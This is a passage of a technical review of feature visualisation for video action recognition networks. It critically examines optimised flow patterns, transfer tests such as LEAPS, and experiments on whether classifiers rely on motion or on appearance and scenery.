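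An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose a class score is the sum of all pixel values, each multiplied by 0.01. In a typical photo of the class, a bow covers 100 pixels with value 1, which adds 1 to the score. Another 10,000 pixels have a faint texture with value 0.01, which also adds 1, so ordinary training does not favour the bow. If an adversary lowers every pixel by 0.02, however, the bow's contribution falls only to 0.98, while the texture's falls to −1. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier rely more on the bow. Gradient ascent on the ordinary classifier produces mostly texture, because raising the 10,000 texture pixels by a small amount adds a hundred times as much to the score as raising the 100 bow pixels by the same amount.

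The real explanation is less certain. *MAGIC* (2022) cites a conjecture that adversarial training keeps a classifier's gradients closer to the set of natural images. This conjecture is compatible with the example but more general.

Optimised patterns from an adversarially trained classifier are readable because of its weights rather than a penalty, but it is a different network from the original. If someone retrained the fusion network this way and got an unmistakable archer, it would show that a network *can* represent archery like that, but the original might still depend on the motion equivalent of faint texture. It is also unclear what would count as a small change to flow. Changing a colour value by 1 out of 255 is invisible, but changing a displacement by one pixel per frame could double the movement of a slow hand.

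Smoothness penalties turn almost anything into soft-edged moving blobs, which can look like limbs. Running the same optimisation on a fusion network with random weights could show how much the penalties contribute to the existing patterns. If viewers saw arms in the random network's patterns about as often as in the trained network's, the arms would come from the penalties.

### Patterns that don't match a unit's behaviour

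Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network can behave normally on photographs while its optimised images show something unrelated. They started with Inception V1 and two of its class outputs, say $F$ for feathers and $D$ for doughnuts. They added a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that is undergoing optimisation. This is an easy distinction, because optimisation starts from noise and never arrives at anything like a photograph. They then wired up three more units, which in effect compute

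$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

with a very large constant $k$. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and the new output $A$ equals $F$. During optimisation, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Unit $A$ therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but anyone who optimises an image for it gets a doughnut. Geirhos et al. did this to the whole last layer, giving every class the picture of some other class, and the accuracy on ImageNet only fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

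A second method needed no added classifier. Optimised images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so the method adds a component that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. This gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same optimised image, without changing the network's accuracy.

The manipulated networks show that a network's behaviour on optimised inputs can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on real ones, although nobody suspects that the action recognition networks were manipulated. Geirhos et al. then looked for a milder mismatch in an ordinary Inception V1. For each layer, they compared the activations produced by the optimised image for a class with those produced by photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and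 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes.

The similarity was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those first two thirds, the activations for an optimised image of a cat were about as different from those for photographs of cats as the activations for a photograph of a pizza were. Optimised images have odd colours and textures, so some difference is to be expected in the earliest layers, but Geirhos et al. point out that the difference persisted in layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images.

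That conclusion is a bit strong. The comparison covers all the units in a layer, and many of them may have little influence on the "cat" output. An optimised image could match real cats on the few hundred units that matter to that output and still differ on thousands of others. Even so, the comparison means that anyone who wants to draw conclusions about real inputs from optimised images has to justify them. It would work just as well for video: one would run real archery clips, real bench-press clips and the Archery pattern through the fusion network, and find the layer where the pattern begins to resemble the archery clips more than the bench-press clips.

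Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a viewer can predict a unit's value for a new input. Suppose the viewer knows the inputs that give the unit its highest and lowest values, and knows those two values, but otherwise knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network. No way of interpreting the two inputs can *guarantee* a smaller error than always guessing halfway between the two values, which is wrong by at most half the range. The viewer can't even be sure whether the new value is closer to the highest or the lowest.

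The same limit applies to very simple functions. Take two features that each vary from 0 to 1, such as the drawing of an arm ($x_1$) and the panning of the camera ($x_2$), and two possible units:

$$f = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \qquad\qquad g = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

$f$ and $g$ both reach their maximum of 1 when both features are at full strength and their minimum of 0 when both are absent, so their optimised inputs are identical. But for a clip with a drawing arm and a steady camera, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. The pattern shows that both movements raise the output, but not which of them the score for a real clip depends on.

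The video patterns are slightly more informative than this, because the energy term penalises strong movement heavily. If the penalty were proportional to the cube of each value and the two features were in different pixels, the optimum for $f$ would have three times as much arm movement as panning (the square root of the ninefold difference in weights). The relative strength of movements in a pattern therefore gives some information about the weights, at least for a unit this simple. In a deep network, the weights that matter change with the input, so those that matter near the optimised pattern may not be those that matter for a real clip.

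The theorem is about guarantees. Participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues answered correctly 82% of the time with optimised images, so ordinary trained networks are evidently not the worst case.

### Hypotheses, diversity and better priors

One defence of optimised patterns is that they suggest hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend the method for exploration but not for confirmation, and always alongside real examples. They note that Olah and colleagues, who developed the most widely used version, also advised combining methods. The moving eyes in the ApplyLipstick pattern are a good example of exploration. But the statement that the class outputs are "well matched to their classes" is a conclusion, so this defence doesn't cover it.

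Another reply is that people should see several different patterns for each unit. The low accuracy with one reference image suggests that this helps. But Zimmermann and colleagues used nine optimised images per unit, chosen to be diverse, and these were still no more useful than photographs. Showing several flow patterns per unit would still be an easy improvement.

The third reply is that older methods used poor priors. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) replace maximisation with matching. They run 50 photographs of a class through the network and record how strongly each feature responds across the picture. Then they change a noise image until its responses have the same distribution. To do this, they sort each feature's responses by size, for both the image and the photographs, and reduce the squared differences between the two lists. Sorting discards position, so the new image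 must contain about as much fur or wheel as the photographs, but it can appear anywhere. This discourages the repetition that maximisation tends to produce.

The VITAL study, with 58 people, included a kind of test that the motion patterns lack. Participants described class images in their own words without seeing the label, and a language model measured how close each description came to the class name. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods, on a scale where 1 means identical. Near the bottom of the range (the 5% quantile), VITAL scored close to 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others. These scores measure similarity, not the percentage of correct answers, so they don't show how many images people recognised.

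A second study, with 42 people, used the patch task on four class outputs and nine hidden units:

| Method | Class outputs | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| The method of Olah and colleagues | 90.48% | 87.30% |

The figure in the bottom row is far above the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues found for the same kind of image. The network was different and there were only thirteen units, so perhaps the trials were easier. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do with no visualisation.

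The question about priors is more pressing for VITAL, because the objective that Görgün and colleagues print for class outputs doesn't contain the class score. The class affects the objective only through the choice of the 50 photographs, and when they chose photographs without regard to class, the images lost their coherence. A VITAL image of a class therefore shows the features that the network's layers detect in pictures of that class, whether or not the class output uses them. When Görgün and colleagues also weighted each feature by its relevance to the output, the image for a mushroom class called agaric showed little more than the cap and its colour. They describe a trade-off between images that people find easy to interpret and images that are faithful to the network's reasoning.

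Nobody seems to have tried this method on optical flow. It is known to fail on some scenes with complicated spatial arrangements, such as an ambulance, and actions depend heavily on arrangement in both space and time. If it did work, 50 archery clips would probably produce a convincing archer. But in the unweighted version, as with a learned generator, the archer would come from the clips, regardless of what the Archery output depended on.

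## Do the patterns hold up in other networks?

An optimised pattern depends on one particular set of weights. The Archery pattern may raise the fusion network's Archery output because it contains something like an archer, or because it happens to suit that network's filters. A verifier network, which has learned the same classes but played no part in the optimisation, can help to separate these explanations. If the pattern shows archery, the verifier should classify it as archery too. This transfer test needs no human viewers, so it can easily cover every class.

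Neither a pass nor a failure would be conclusive. A pass largely rules out that the pattern exploits a quirk of a single network, but two networks trained on the same clips can learn the same shortcut. If the camera pans slowly from the archer to the target in most archery clips, for example, both networks might give a high Archery score to a pattern that contains only a slow pan. A pattern might also fail because optimised patterns don't look like real video. The verifier could misclassify it because of its strange colours or textures, even though a person would see an archer in it.

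Nobody appears to have run this test on the original flow patterns. Feichtenhofer and colleagues had suitable networks, since they visualise two-stream networks built on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception. The best available evidence comes from colour video instead.

### The LEAPS experiment

Stergiou and Deligiannis ran a transfer test as part of their evaluation of LEAPS, using networks trained on Kinetics-400, the version of Kinetics with 400 classes. LEAPS starts with a video of random noise and changes it over 2,000 steps to lower this total:

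$$L = L_{CE}(x, y) + L_{prim}(x, v) + r\,\big(R_{coh}(x) + R_{feat}(x)\big)$$

- $L_{CE}$ is the classification loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the target class $y$.
- $L_{prim}$ compares the optimised video $x$ with $v$, a real clip of the class. At every layer of the network, it averages each feature over all positions and times, and compares the averages for the two videos.
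- $R_{coh}$ is the coherence penalty described earlier.
- $R_{feat}$ involves the verifier, a small convolutional network called X3D-S. Its batch normalisation layers store the typical mean and variance of every feature over the training clips, and $R_{feat}$ penalises a video whose features in the verifier have different ones.
- $r$ sets the weight of the two regularisers.

For comparison, Stergiou and Deligiannis adapted the activation maximisation of Feichtenhofer et al. to colour video. The table gives the percentage of optimised videos that the network under study and the verifier assigned to the intended class. The first two networks are convolutional, and Video Swin-B is a transformer, which cuts the video into small blocks and learns which blocks to combine.

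| Network under study | Activation maximisation: network itself | Activation maximisation: verifier | Full LEAPS: network itself | Full LEAPS: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-50 | 41.4% | 5.8% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| X3D-M | 33.2% | 5.6% | 90.3% | 82.5% |
| Video Swin-B | 25.6% | 2.2% | 87.4% | 74.3% |

Ten activation-maximisation runs for each class give 4,000 videos per network. The verifier classified about 232 of the 3D ResNet-50's videos as intended, whereas random guessing would get 10 right on average, or 0.25%. A preference for certain classes can't explain the surplus, because a verifier that labelled every video "archery" would also be right for exactly 10 of them. So something in the videos does transfer to the verifier, but not often.

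The successes could be concentrated in a few classes. If 23 of the 400 classes in Kinetics-400 transferred every time and the rest never did, the total would be almost the same. Stergiou and Deligiannis give only the averages, and a breakdown by class would show whether, for example, archery transfers more often than bench pressing or the clean and jerk.

### A weak baseline

Most of the baseline videos failed on the network that produced them, so their verifier accuracy of 2–6% is weak evidence against activation maximisation. A video for "archery" that the 3D ResNet-50 itself doesn't classify as archery is a poor test of whether what that network has learned about archery transfers to other networks.

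Counting only the videos that succeeded on the original network partly corrects for failed optimisation. If every video that passed on the verifier was among them, the verifier accepted 14% of the baseline's successful videos for the 3D ResNet-50 (5.8 divided by 41.4), 17% for X3D-M and 9% for Video Swin-B. The real proportions may be lower, because some videos may have passed only on the verifier. The same calculation gives 79%, 91% and 85% for full LEAPS. So the baseline does badly even after this correction.

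Many of the baseline's successes on the original network were probably narrow too. Stergiou and Deligiannis also report the Inception Score, which is 1 if a network gives every video the same probabilities and rises towards the number of classes as its predictions become confident and varied. The baseline videos score 1.4 on the 3D ResNet-50. In the simplest case, where the intended class gets a probability $p$ and the other 399 classes share the rest equally, a score of 1.4 corresponds to a $p$ of about 12%, and the full LEAPS videos' score of 9.0 to about 48%. These conversions are rough.

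It is odd that the optimisation did so badly, because video networks are usually easy to push towards a chosen class. In *Back to the Feature*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the pixels of real clips to push a Video Swin network that classifies facial expressions towards a target class. The network switched to that class essentially every time, although the changed frames still scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity to the originals.

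Heavy penalties or a poor choice of step size seem more likely to explain the first baseline's poor results than its maximising the raw class score instead of the probability. Stergiou and Deligiannis also included a second baseline, adapted from *Inceptionism*, which uses the probability, and it did even worse, with 34.5%, 18.1% and 15.9% on the networks under study.

Nobody can check this from the published settings. The supplement by Stergiou and Deligiannis lists the weights that LEAPS used for each of sixteen networks, found by a separate search for each. It lists no penalty weights for activation maximisation and doesn't mention a search for them. They had no particular incentive to tune a rival method well, and their numbers are best read as what activation maximisation achieves on colour video without much tuning.

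The input also differs. In colour video, the optimiser can't set displacements directly, so it can produce movement only by drawing something in one frame and again in a slightly different place in the next. It can also raise the score with flicker or fine texture, neither of which it could put into a flow field in the same form. Flow patterns might therefore transfer better than colour videos. They might also transfer badly for reasons specific to flow, and we can't determine which from the LEAPS numbers.

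Anyone with the original code could run a proper test with little effort. They would give the UCF101 flow patterns, at every γ and from several random starts, to the motion stream of a network with a different design (the verifier). They would also give it the real flow of test clips, to show how accurate it can be, and patterns from a network with random weights, as a control. The verifier's mistakes would be informative too, because a BenchPress pattern that it classifies as CleanAndJerk has at least kept the barbell movement, unlike one that it classifies as PlayingFlute.

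### Where the LEAPS scores come from

The much higher LEAPS scores would be good news for class patterns if they came from the class output. Most of the credit seems to belong to the real clip. Stergiou and Deligiannis varied how many of the network's layers took part in the comparison with the clip, counting from the input:

| Layers compared with the real clip | 3D ResNet-50: itself | 3D ResNet-50: verifier | X3D-M: itself | X3D-M: verifier |
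|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 19.0% | 4.1% | 15.8% | 3.9% |
| First 40% | 23.4% | 9.5% | 18.3% | 5.4% |
| First 60% | 41.8% | 23.4% | 32.6% | 18.7% |
| First 80% | 69.3% | 54.6% | 55.0% | 37.2% |
| All | 86.7% | 68.5% | 90.3% | 82.5% |

The last row is the full method, so the other rows presumably also used the classification loss and both regularisers (the coherence penalty and the verifier's own statistics). If so, these were not enough to make LEAPS transfer better than the activation-maximisation baseline in the first row, where the comparison is limited to the early layers. Transfer improves as deeper layers are added to the comparison, and those are the layers where the features of a real archery clip contain the most information about archery.

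So LEAPS resembles VITAL, the image method that matches features of real photographs. The success of LEAPS suggests that the deep features of different networks have a lot in common and that one can rebuild a recognisable action from them, but it isn't evidence about what the class output responds to. One could get such evidence by using a real bench-press clip for the comparison and "archery" as the target class. If an archer still appeared, it would have come from the class output.

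Stergiou and Deligiannis have one example that points in this direction. In their clip for "playing trumpet", something hides more than half of the instrument, and they consider the optimised videos evidence that LEAPS can produce features relevant to the class. But the visible part may be enough to activate most of the network's trumpet features, and averaging over positions discards the fact that the rest was hidden.

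Using the verifier's statistics is a more obvious problem, since $R_{feat}$ adjusts each video to suit the network that later evaluates it. Stergiou and Deligiannis also report results without this term. The verifier's accuracy falls from 68.5% to 55.8% for the 3D ResNet-50, from 82.5% to 65.6% for X3D-M, and from 74.3% to 63.8% for Video Swin-B. The drops are substantial, but accuracy remains far above the baseline's.

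The drop is largest for X3D-M, which belongs to the same family as the verifier. Full LEAPS reaches 76–84% on the verifier for the three other members of the X3D family and 65–76% for the twelve other networks tested. A related design evidently makes transfer somewhat easier. A third network, unrelated to the verifier or the network under study and not used in the objective, would have given a better test.

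The LEAPS videos also hint at what video networks associate with actions. Stergiou and Deligiannis observe that the videos for throwing a ball, eating spaghetti and the snatch (another barbell lift) concentrate on the objects. The person is more prominent in the videos for ballet, running on a treadmill and baby crawling, which was also one of the 2018 classes. These are their own interpretations, and they knew the labels when they made them.

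### Textures that jitter

Colour video is also difficult because viewers have to separate the movement from the things that move. In *Feature Visualization in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Li (2025) address this by splitting an optimised video into one still image and a series of deformation fields. They studied kernels, the learned filters inside a network, rather than class outputs. The kernels came from two action recognition networks, C3D and I3D, and from a 3D VQ-VAE, which learns to compress and reconstruct videos and has no classes.

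They proceed in two stages. In the first, they optimise a video of 16 frames, each 128 by 128 pixels, to activate the chosen kernel, with small random shifts and changes of scale in space and time. In the second, they look for a still image $I$ and a deformation field $D_t$ for each frame that together reproduce the video:

$$V_t(p) \approx I\big(p + D_t(p)\big)$$

Here $V_t(p)$ is the colour of frame $t$ at position $p$, taken from the still image at a point displaced by $D_t(p)$. Penalties keep the image and the fields smooth and the image close to the first frame. The difference between successive fields gives the movement from frame to frame, much as optical flow does. When Li and Li optimised the image and the fields for the kernel in a single stage, the optimisation often failed to produce a meaningful result.

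They found that many kernels respond most strongly to patches of texture that jitter, with neighbouring patches moving in different directions, and that the movements become more complicated in deeper layers. Such motion is very different from an arm drawing a bow. If class patterns in colour video contain the same kind of jitter, that would help explain the baseline's poor transfer, because there is little reason to expect another network's kernels to respond to the same jitter.

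But some of the movement may come from the split. Suppose a patch of the optimised video has vertical stripes, each 4 pixels wide, and that black and white swap places in every frame. The patch only flickers, but swapping the colours gives exactly the same picture as sliding the stripes 4 pixels to the left or right. The deformation field can only represent the change as movement, so it will show the stripes jumping back and forth, and the direction may differ from one patch to the next. The penalty on the fields discourages such differences but doesn't prevent them. This ambiguity arises when patterns repeat, and Li and Li describe the optimised videos as often repetitive.

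The first stage also has no penalty on change over time, so these videos are closest to the flow patterns at γ = 0, where rapid oscillation appeared too. Jitter may be rare in the videos the kernels normally process and still produce their strongest responses.

Li and Li judged their results by eye, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. They could still have put the reconstructed video back into the network and measured whether the kernel's activation stayed high or collapsed. This would have shown whether the still image and the movement together account for the kernel's response, or whether the split lost what the kernel was responding to.

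### Moving skeletons

An input that consists only of a body cannot contain flicker or texture. In *Looking Under the Hood*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University, Patil (2019) applied activation maximisation to a network that recognises actions from skeletons. Each frame has 75 numbers, three coordinates for each of 25 joints, whereas a single flow field in the fusion network has about 100,000. The network is an LSTM, which takes in one frame at a time and carries information forward. It learned 49 single-person actions from NTU RGB+D, a large collection of depth-camera recordings.

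Patil started from a real clip of someone throwing and changed the joint positions to raise the output for "throw". After one step without constraints, the shape was no longer recognisably human, and the middle of the spine had moved to the top. The network treats every coordinate as a separate number, and nothing in the optimisation keeps the forearm the same length.

So Patil added anatomy. The 24 bones had to keep their average length from the clip, and certain joint angles had to stay within limits, such as 160 to 180 degrees for the middle of the spine. If $d$ is the change that the gradient asks for, the method applies the nearest permitted change instead:

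$$\min_{d'} \; (d - d')^2 \quad \text{subject to the constraints}$$

One such step gave a readable result. The person still throws, but starts from a lower crouch with the left arm more curled and the left shoulder dipped. The crouch fits another finding in the thesis, that the "throw" output is sensitive to the middle of the spine as well as the hands, probably because the torso rises or dips in the clips. This is a plausible, specific hypothesis about the network that one wouldn't get from its accuracy.

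The readable throw comes mostly from the original clip, though, since a single step doesn't change much. When Patil took more steps, the output peaked after 12, by which point the skeleton had become what the thesis calls a "floating contortionist". It hung in mid-air with its joints nearly on top of one another, but still satisfied every constraint.

This result counts against the idea that activation maximisation fails only because of pixel noise. The input could only be a body with bones of the right length, yet the motion with the highest "throw" score looked nothing like throwing. Patil treats this as a warning about inputs that could fool the network. However, the constraints allowed limbs to pass through each other and joints to accelerate impossibly fast, so there was no counterpart to γ. The thesis also covers only one action in detail. The output falls again after step 12, which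 suggests that the steps were too large for the optimisation to settle on a proper maximum.

Skeletons would be well suited to the tests that the flow patterns lack. People can watch a stick figure without learning a colour scheme, and other networks trained on NTU RGB+D could be used to check the patterns.

### Video generators

Recent work mostly uses a generator to keep the input realistic. For still images, *DEXTER* (2025) uses one to maximise the class outputs of image classifiers. The nearest equivalent for video is the method in *Back to the Feature*, which Wang and colleagues apply to Video Swin Transformers. Its goal differs slightly from that of activation maximisation, since it looks for a small change to a real clip that makes the classifier choose another class.

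Their generator takes the first frame of a clip and some random noise, and produces a video that continues from that frame and varies with the noise. They first adjust the noise until the generator roughly reproduces the real clip. Then they adjust it further to raise the probability of the target class, with a penalty that keeps the colours of the frames similar to the original. The text prompt is the same for every class, so it can't steer the generator towards the target class. A four-second video takes about two hours to generate on a powerful graphics processor.

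The simplest experiment used synthetic videos in which an object moves up, down, left or right. No single frame shows the direction, so a classifier has to use movement. In 97% of cases the new video had the intended class, and in the published examples the object visibly moves in the new direction. An input optimised for a transformer's class output can therefore show exactly the motion in the label. But the generator had received extra training on these videos, so it could hardly have produced anything but an object moving in some direction.

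For real actions, Wang and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier for the 60 actions of NTU RGB+D, which was right for 54.2% of test clips. When the target was "kicking", the new videos showed somebody stepping backwards, and nobody kicked. The researchers found that many of the "kicking" training clips show two people, one kicking and the other moving back to avoid the kick.

The result is convincing because it contradicts the label, as the moving eyes do in the ApplyLipstick pattern, and here the training clips suggest a cause. Wang and colleagues didn't test real clips of people stepping backwards, so the classifier might make this mistake mainly on generated videos.

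The kicking example also shows how a transfer test can mislead. Wang and colleagues don't report one, but a second network trained on the same clips could also learn to associate retreating with kicking. It might well classify the new videos as kicking, and they would then pass the test without containing a kick. A network trained on kicks from another source, such as football matches or martial arts films, would be more likely to expose the problem.

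In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) used a video generator to make videos that would strongly activate chosen regions of the human brain, as predicted by a model built on a video network. A gradient-based method that works for still images failed to generate meaningful videos, and its results scored below the average natural video. They succeeded by searching over text prompts instead. The search generates a video for each of 20 prompts, keeps the 30% of prompts whose videos score highest, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. It needs only a score for each video, so it could in principle maximise the Archery output of any classifier, though they didn't try class outputs.

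Tang and colleagues also ran a control that would suit the original patterns. They compared each optimised video's score with that of a still video made by repeating its first frame. Movement added 0.61 units of predicted activity in a brain region known for processing motion, but only 0.14 in one known for processing faces. For the fusion network, one could keep the optimised Archery image, set the optimised flow to zero, and measure the Archery output again. The drop would show how much of the score depends on the pattern's movement, at least when it is paired with that image.

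## Do video classifiers rely on the motion when they classify real clips?

Testing whether video classifiers rely on motion when they classify real clips requires removing the motion from those clips. Setting the flow of an optimised pattern to zero would only show how much the classifier's response to that pattern depends on its movement.

### Freezing a clip

The simplest way to remove movement from the input of a network that takes in colour frames is to repeat one frame for the length of the clip. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues did this with C3D in *What Makes a Video a Video* (2018). C3D processes 16 frames at once, using filters that extend over time as well as across the picture. On the first split of UCF101, it classified 79% of ordinary clips correctly, but only 54% when all 16 frames were the same. On Kinetics, its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%.

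Huang et al. pointed out two possible causes of the 25-point drop other than reliance on motion. C3D was trained on ordinary clips, so a completely still clip is an unfamiliar input and could lower performance even if the model doesn't need the missing motion. The repeated frame may also be a poor one, such as an empty scene from an ice-skating clip.

To deal with the strangeness, they trained a generator that turns one frame (or two, four or eight) into a 16-frame clip. It was trained to produce clips whose features in C3D's layers were close to those of the real clip, rather than to predict the real pixels. The generator never received class labels, and its only input for a new clip was the chosen frame. To deal with poor frames, they generated a clip from each candidate frame and kept the one that C3D classified with the highest confidence, whatever the class. This selection considers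 each frame separately, so it adds no information about how the real clip moved.

Generated motion shrank the gap on UCF101 from 25 points to 9, and frame selection reduced it further to 6. On Kinetics, the two steps together cut it from 15 points to 5. With four real frames instead of one, C3D did about as well as with all 16. Huang and colleagues suspect that longer clips help C3D because they include better frames, and not necessarily because they contain finer movement.

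They describe the 6 points as an upper bound on the effect of motion. That is a reasonable bound on how much C3D gets from a clip's real movement that it couldn't get from a still frame. But the reliance claim is about whether the score depends on movement, and 6 points could far understate that dependence. Suppose C3D's Archery output depended heavily on an arm drawing back. Given a picture of an archer about to draw, the generator might well add that movement, because doing so during training would have brought C3D's features closer to the real ones. The score would recover, and archery would count as a class that doesn't need motion.

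The results for individual classes help to distinguish these cases. About 40% of the classes in UCF101 and 35% of those in Kinetics lose less than one point without real motion. WalkingWithDog is one of the least affected, and its generated clip hardly differs from a still image. C3D can evidently recognise this class from the dog alone, without real or generated movement. JugglingBalls gained the most from the generator, which added movement around the juggler. C3D may well rely on movement to recognise juggling, but this movement is so typical of the action that it can be predicted from one frame.

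PushUps depends on its real movement more than any other UCF101 class, even though the generator and the frame selection had already raised its accuracy by 25 points. PlayingFlute is among the classes that depend on movement least. The generator added very little movement to it and helped it less than most classes. In the fusion network, the optimised flow for PlayingFlute shows arms moving below the flute. It would be worth testing whether that network's PlayingFlute output also changes little when real flautists stop moving.

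Huang et al. also looked for motion inside C3D. They recorded a clip's features at pool5, the last layer before the fully connected ones, and produced a new video with matching features. The new video kept the spatial layout of the original but had no visible motion.

This is a single published example, judged by eye. C3D has also reduced the 16 frames to one time step by pool5, so that layer can represent movement only through which features are active, not when they are active. A feature for "arm moving upwards" could exist there without producing a visibly moving arm in the reconstruction. Since PushUps loses accuracy without its real movement, some information about movement must reach the class outputs. The reconstruction therefore suggests that movement accounts for little of what pool5 contains, not that it is absent.

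### What a flow pathway can recognise

The results for C3D don't carry over to the motion pathway of the fusion network. C3D received colour frames, which showed dogs, flutes and lawns as well as movement, whereas the motion pathway receives only optical flow. If the camera is steady and the clip is frozen, every displacement is zero, and the pathway receives the same blank input for archery as for push-ups. The motion stream on its own classifies most test clips correctly, which it couldn't do without movement in the picture.

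They may still carry over to the complete fusion network, whose Archery output could depend almost entirely on the appearance pathway. A flow pathway can also depend on movement without following an action over time. Because flow shows the posture of whatever is moving, as in the barbell patterns, the pathway could recognise a bench presser from the shape of somebody lying under a bar, with the movement only making that shape visible.

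In *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, Ilic, Pock and Wildes tested how well a network can recognise actions from a single flow field. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on single frames from three versions of UCF101. Its accuracy was 65.6% on colour frames and 29.4% on flow fields. On frames from their noise videos, which move random pixels according to the flow of a real clip, it was 1.1%, about chance. They note that the flow pictures alone reveal violin playing and knitting.

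A single flow field includes direction and speed at one moment as well as shape, so the 29.4% doesn't come from outlines alone. Still, it shows that a network can recognise a good number of actions in flow without any information about how the movement develops. The stack of ten flow fields adds only 0.4 seconds, and a barbell may simply rise throughout that time.

Several simple changes to the stack would separate these kinds of information:

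| Input to the motion pathway | Outline of what moves | Direction and speed in each part | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real ten flow fields | yes | yes | yes |
| One of the fields, repeated ten times | yes | yes | no |
| The same field with one displacement for everything that moves, repeated | yes | no | no |
| Zero everywhere | no | no | no |

If the CleanAndJerk output stayed high down to the third row, the motion pathway would be recognising a silhouette. The optimised pattern for that class, which shows an upright body under a weight, is compatible with this. Repeating a field would also create an unusual input, as repeating a frame did for C3D. It may be less unusual, though, because many real movements barely change in 0.4 seconds.

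### Removing the appearance instead

The noise videos are the opposite of the frozen clips, because they remove everything that a single frame shows and keep the movement. As described earlier, people can recognise actions in them. The ten participants got 89.8% right, compared with 98.9% on the original colour clips. Most of their errors were on clips in which the camera panned or zoomed suddenly.

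Ilic and colleagues also tested 11 action recognition networks, including two-stream networks, transformers and networks with filters that extend over time. All of them did notably worse on the noise videos than they did on colour clips, and much worse than people did. The networks were trained on noise videos before the test, and the participants had seen four labelled examples of each action. The experiment therefore shows how well each design can learn from movement alone. A network trained on ordinary clips could make better or worse use of the movement in them.

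The answer also depends on which actions are tested. A single-frame network often confuses the five actions in the human test, which include push-ups. They belong to UCF101's Body Motion group, in which at least five classes have a single-frame accuracy below 25%. Archery and the two barbell lifts belong to the Sports group, where single frames generally work better. Movement should therefore help a network more with push-ups than with archery, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues found for PushUps.

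In *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, Kumar and Giese tested reliance on motion more directly by training networks only on ordinary clips. Their 22 human participants had no practice on noise videos either. The participants correctly classified 98.9% of colour clips, 84.0% of noise videos and 78.7% of videos in a harder version made of sparse moving dots, where other dots kept appearing at random in the background. Random guessing would give 20%.

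Kumar and Giese took networks already trained on Kinetics and trained them further on 409 colour clips of the five actions. Established designs such as I3D, SlowFast, TimeSformer and MViTv2 did well on new colour clips, but their accuracy dropped sharply on noise clips that kept the movement and removed the appearance. Whatever they had learned about movement was not enough to recognise it without its usual appearance. Part of the drop may come from noise being an unfamiliar input, but people cope with it much better.

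Kumar and Giese then built a network with one pathway for colour and one for optical flow. On the videos without appearance cues, it was more accurate than the other networks but less accurate than people. This accuracy depended on the flow pathway, while the colour pathway mainly helped with ordinary clips.

Their flow pathway has a filter to suppress the flickering dots. For each pixel, the filter represents the direction of movement at every point in the surrounding 9 by 9 square as an arrow of length 1, then averages the arrows. The average has length 1 if all the arrows point the same way, and length 0 if half point left and half point right. The filter removes movement where this length is below 0.3 and weakens it where the length is moderate. It therefore favours regions that move together, as the smoothness penalty does in the optimised flow patterns.

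The result is encouraging for two-stream networks like the one with the Archery pattern, but the test is easy for them. Their motion pathway takes flow as input, and a noise video has roughly the same flow as the clip it was made from, so the pathway receives nearly its usual input. The result shows that a motion pathway can recognise an action when the colour pathway provides no useful information. The class output may depend much less on the motion pathway for an ordinary archery clip, where the bow is visible.

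### Static information and scenery

Other studies have looked for motion information in the hidden units. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022) defines static information as what single frames provide, and dynamic information as what only several frames together can provide. It presents a method that uses pairs of videos to count the units in each layer that encode each kind.

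In a dynamic pair, both videos come from the same clip and show the same movement, but they differ in visual style, including colours and textures. In a static pair, the individual frames contain the same information but the dynamics differ. The method estimates the mutual information between a unit's values for the two videos, which measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about the other. A unit counts as dynamic if its values agree in dynamic pairs but not in static ones. *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022) also examines units that encode both static and dynamic information.

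A weakness of restyling a video, as Ilic and colleagues point out, is that single frames remain informative. A bow drawn in pencil and a bow painted in watercolour have the same curved outline. A unit that detects this outline would respond similarly to both styles and could count partly as dynamic, although one frame is enough to activate it. The count also describes only what the units encode, so a layer might have hundreds of dynamic units that the Archery output barely uses.

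Relying on static information isn't necessarily a fault in a classifier. A single frame can show a bow, an arm at full draw and a mown field. The bow and the arm are part of archery, while the field is just where people tend to do it.

*Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019) is about scene bias, a classifier's reliance on the setting of an action. If a dataset shows dancing mostly in studios, a network can learn to recognise studios and then fail on somebody dancing in a shopping centre. Summarising this and related studies in *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) write that action recognition models can rely heavily on scene context instead of the movement that defines the action.

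Movement can also be a shortcut, since camera operators may move the camera in a particular way when filming certain actions. Musa and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two recent video networks trained on unlabelled video, contain information about camera movement. For each of 15 properties, such as panning left or zooming in, they averaged the network's features over the whole clip and trained a linear classifier on them. They measured success by ROC AUC, the probability that a clip with the property gets a higher score than one without it, so 50% is chance.

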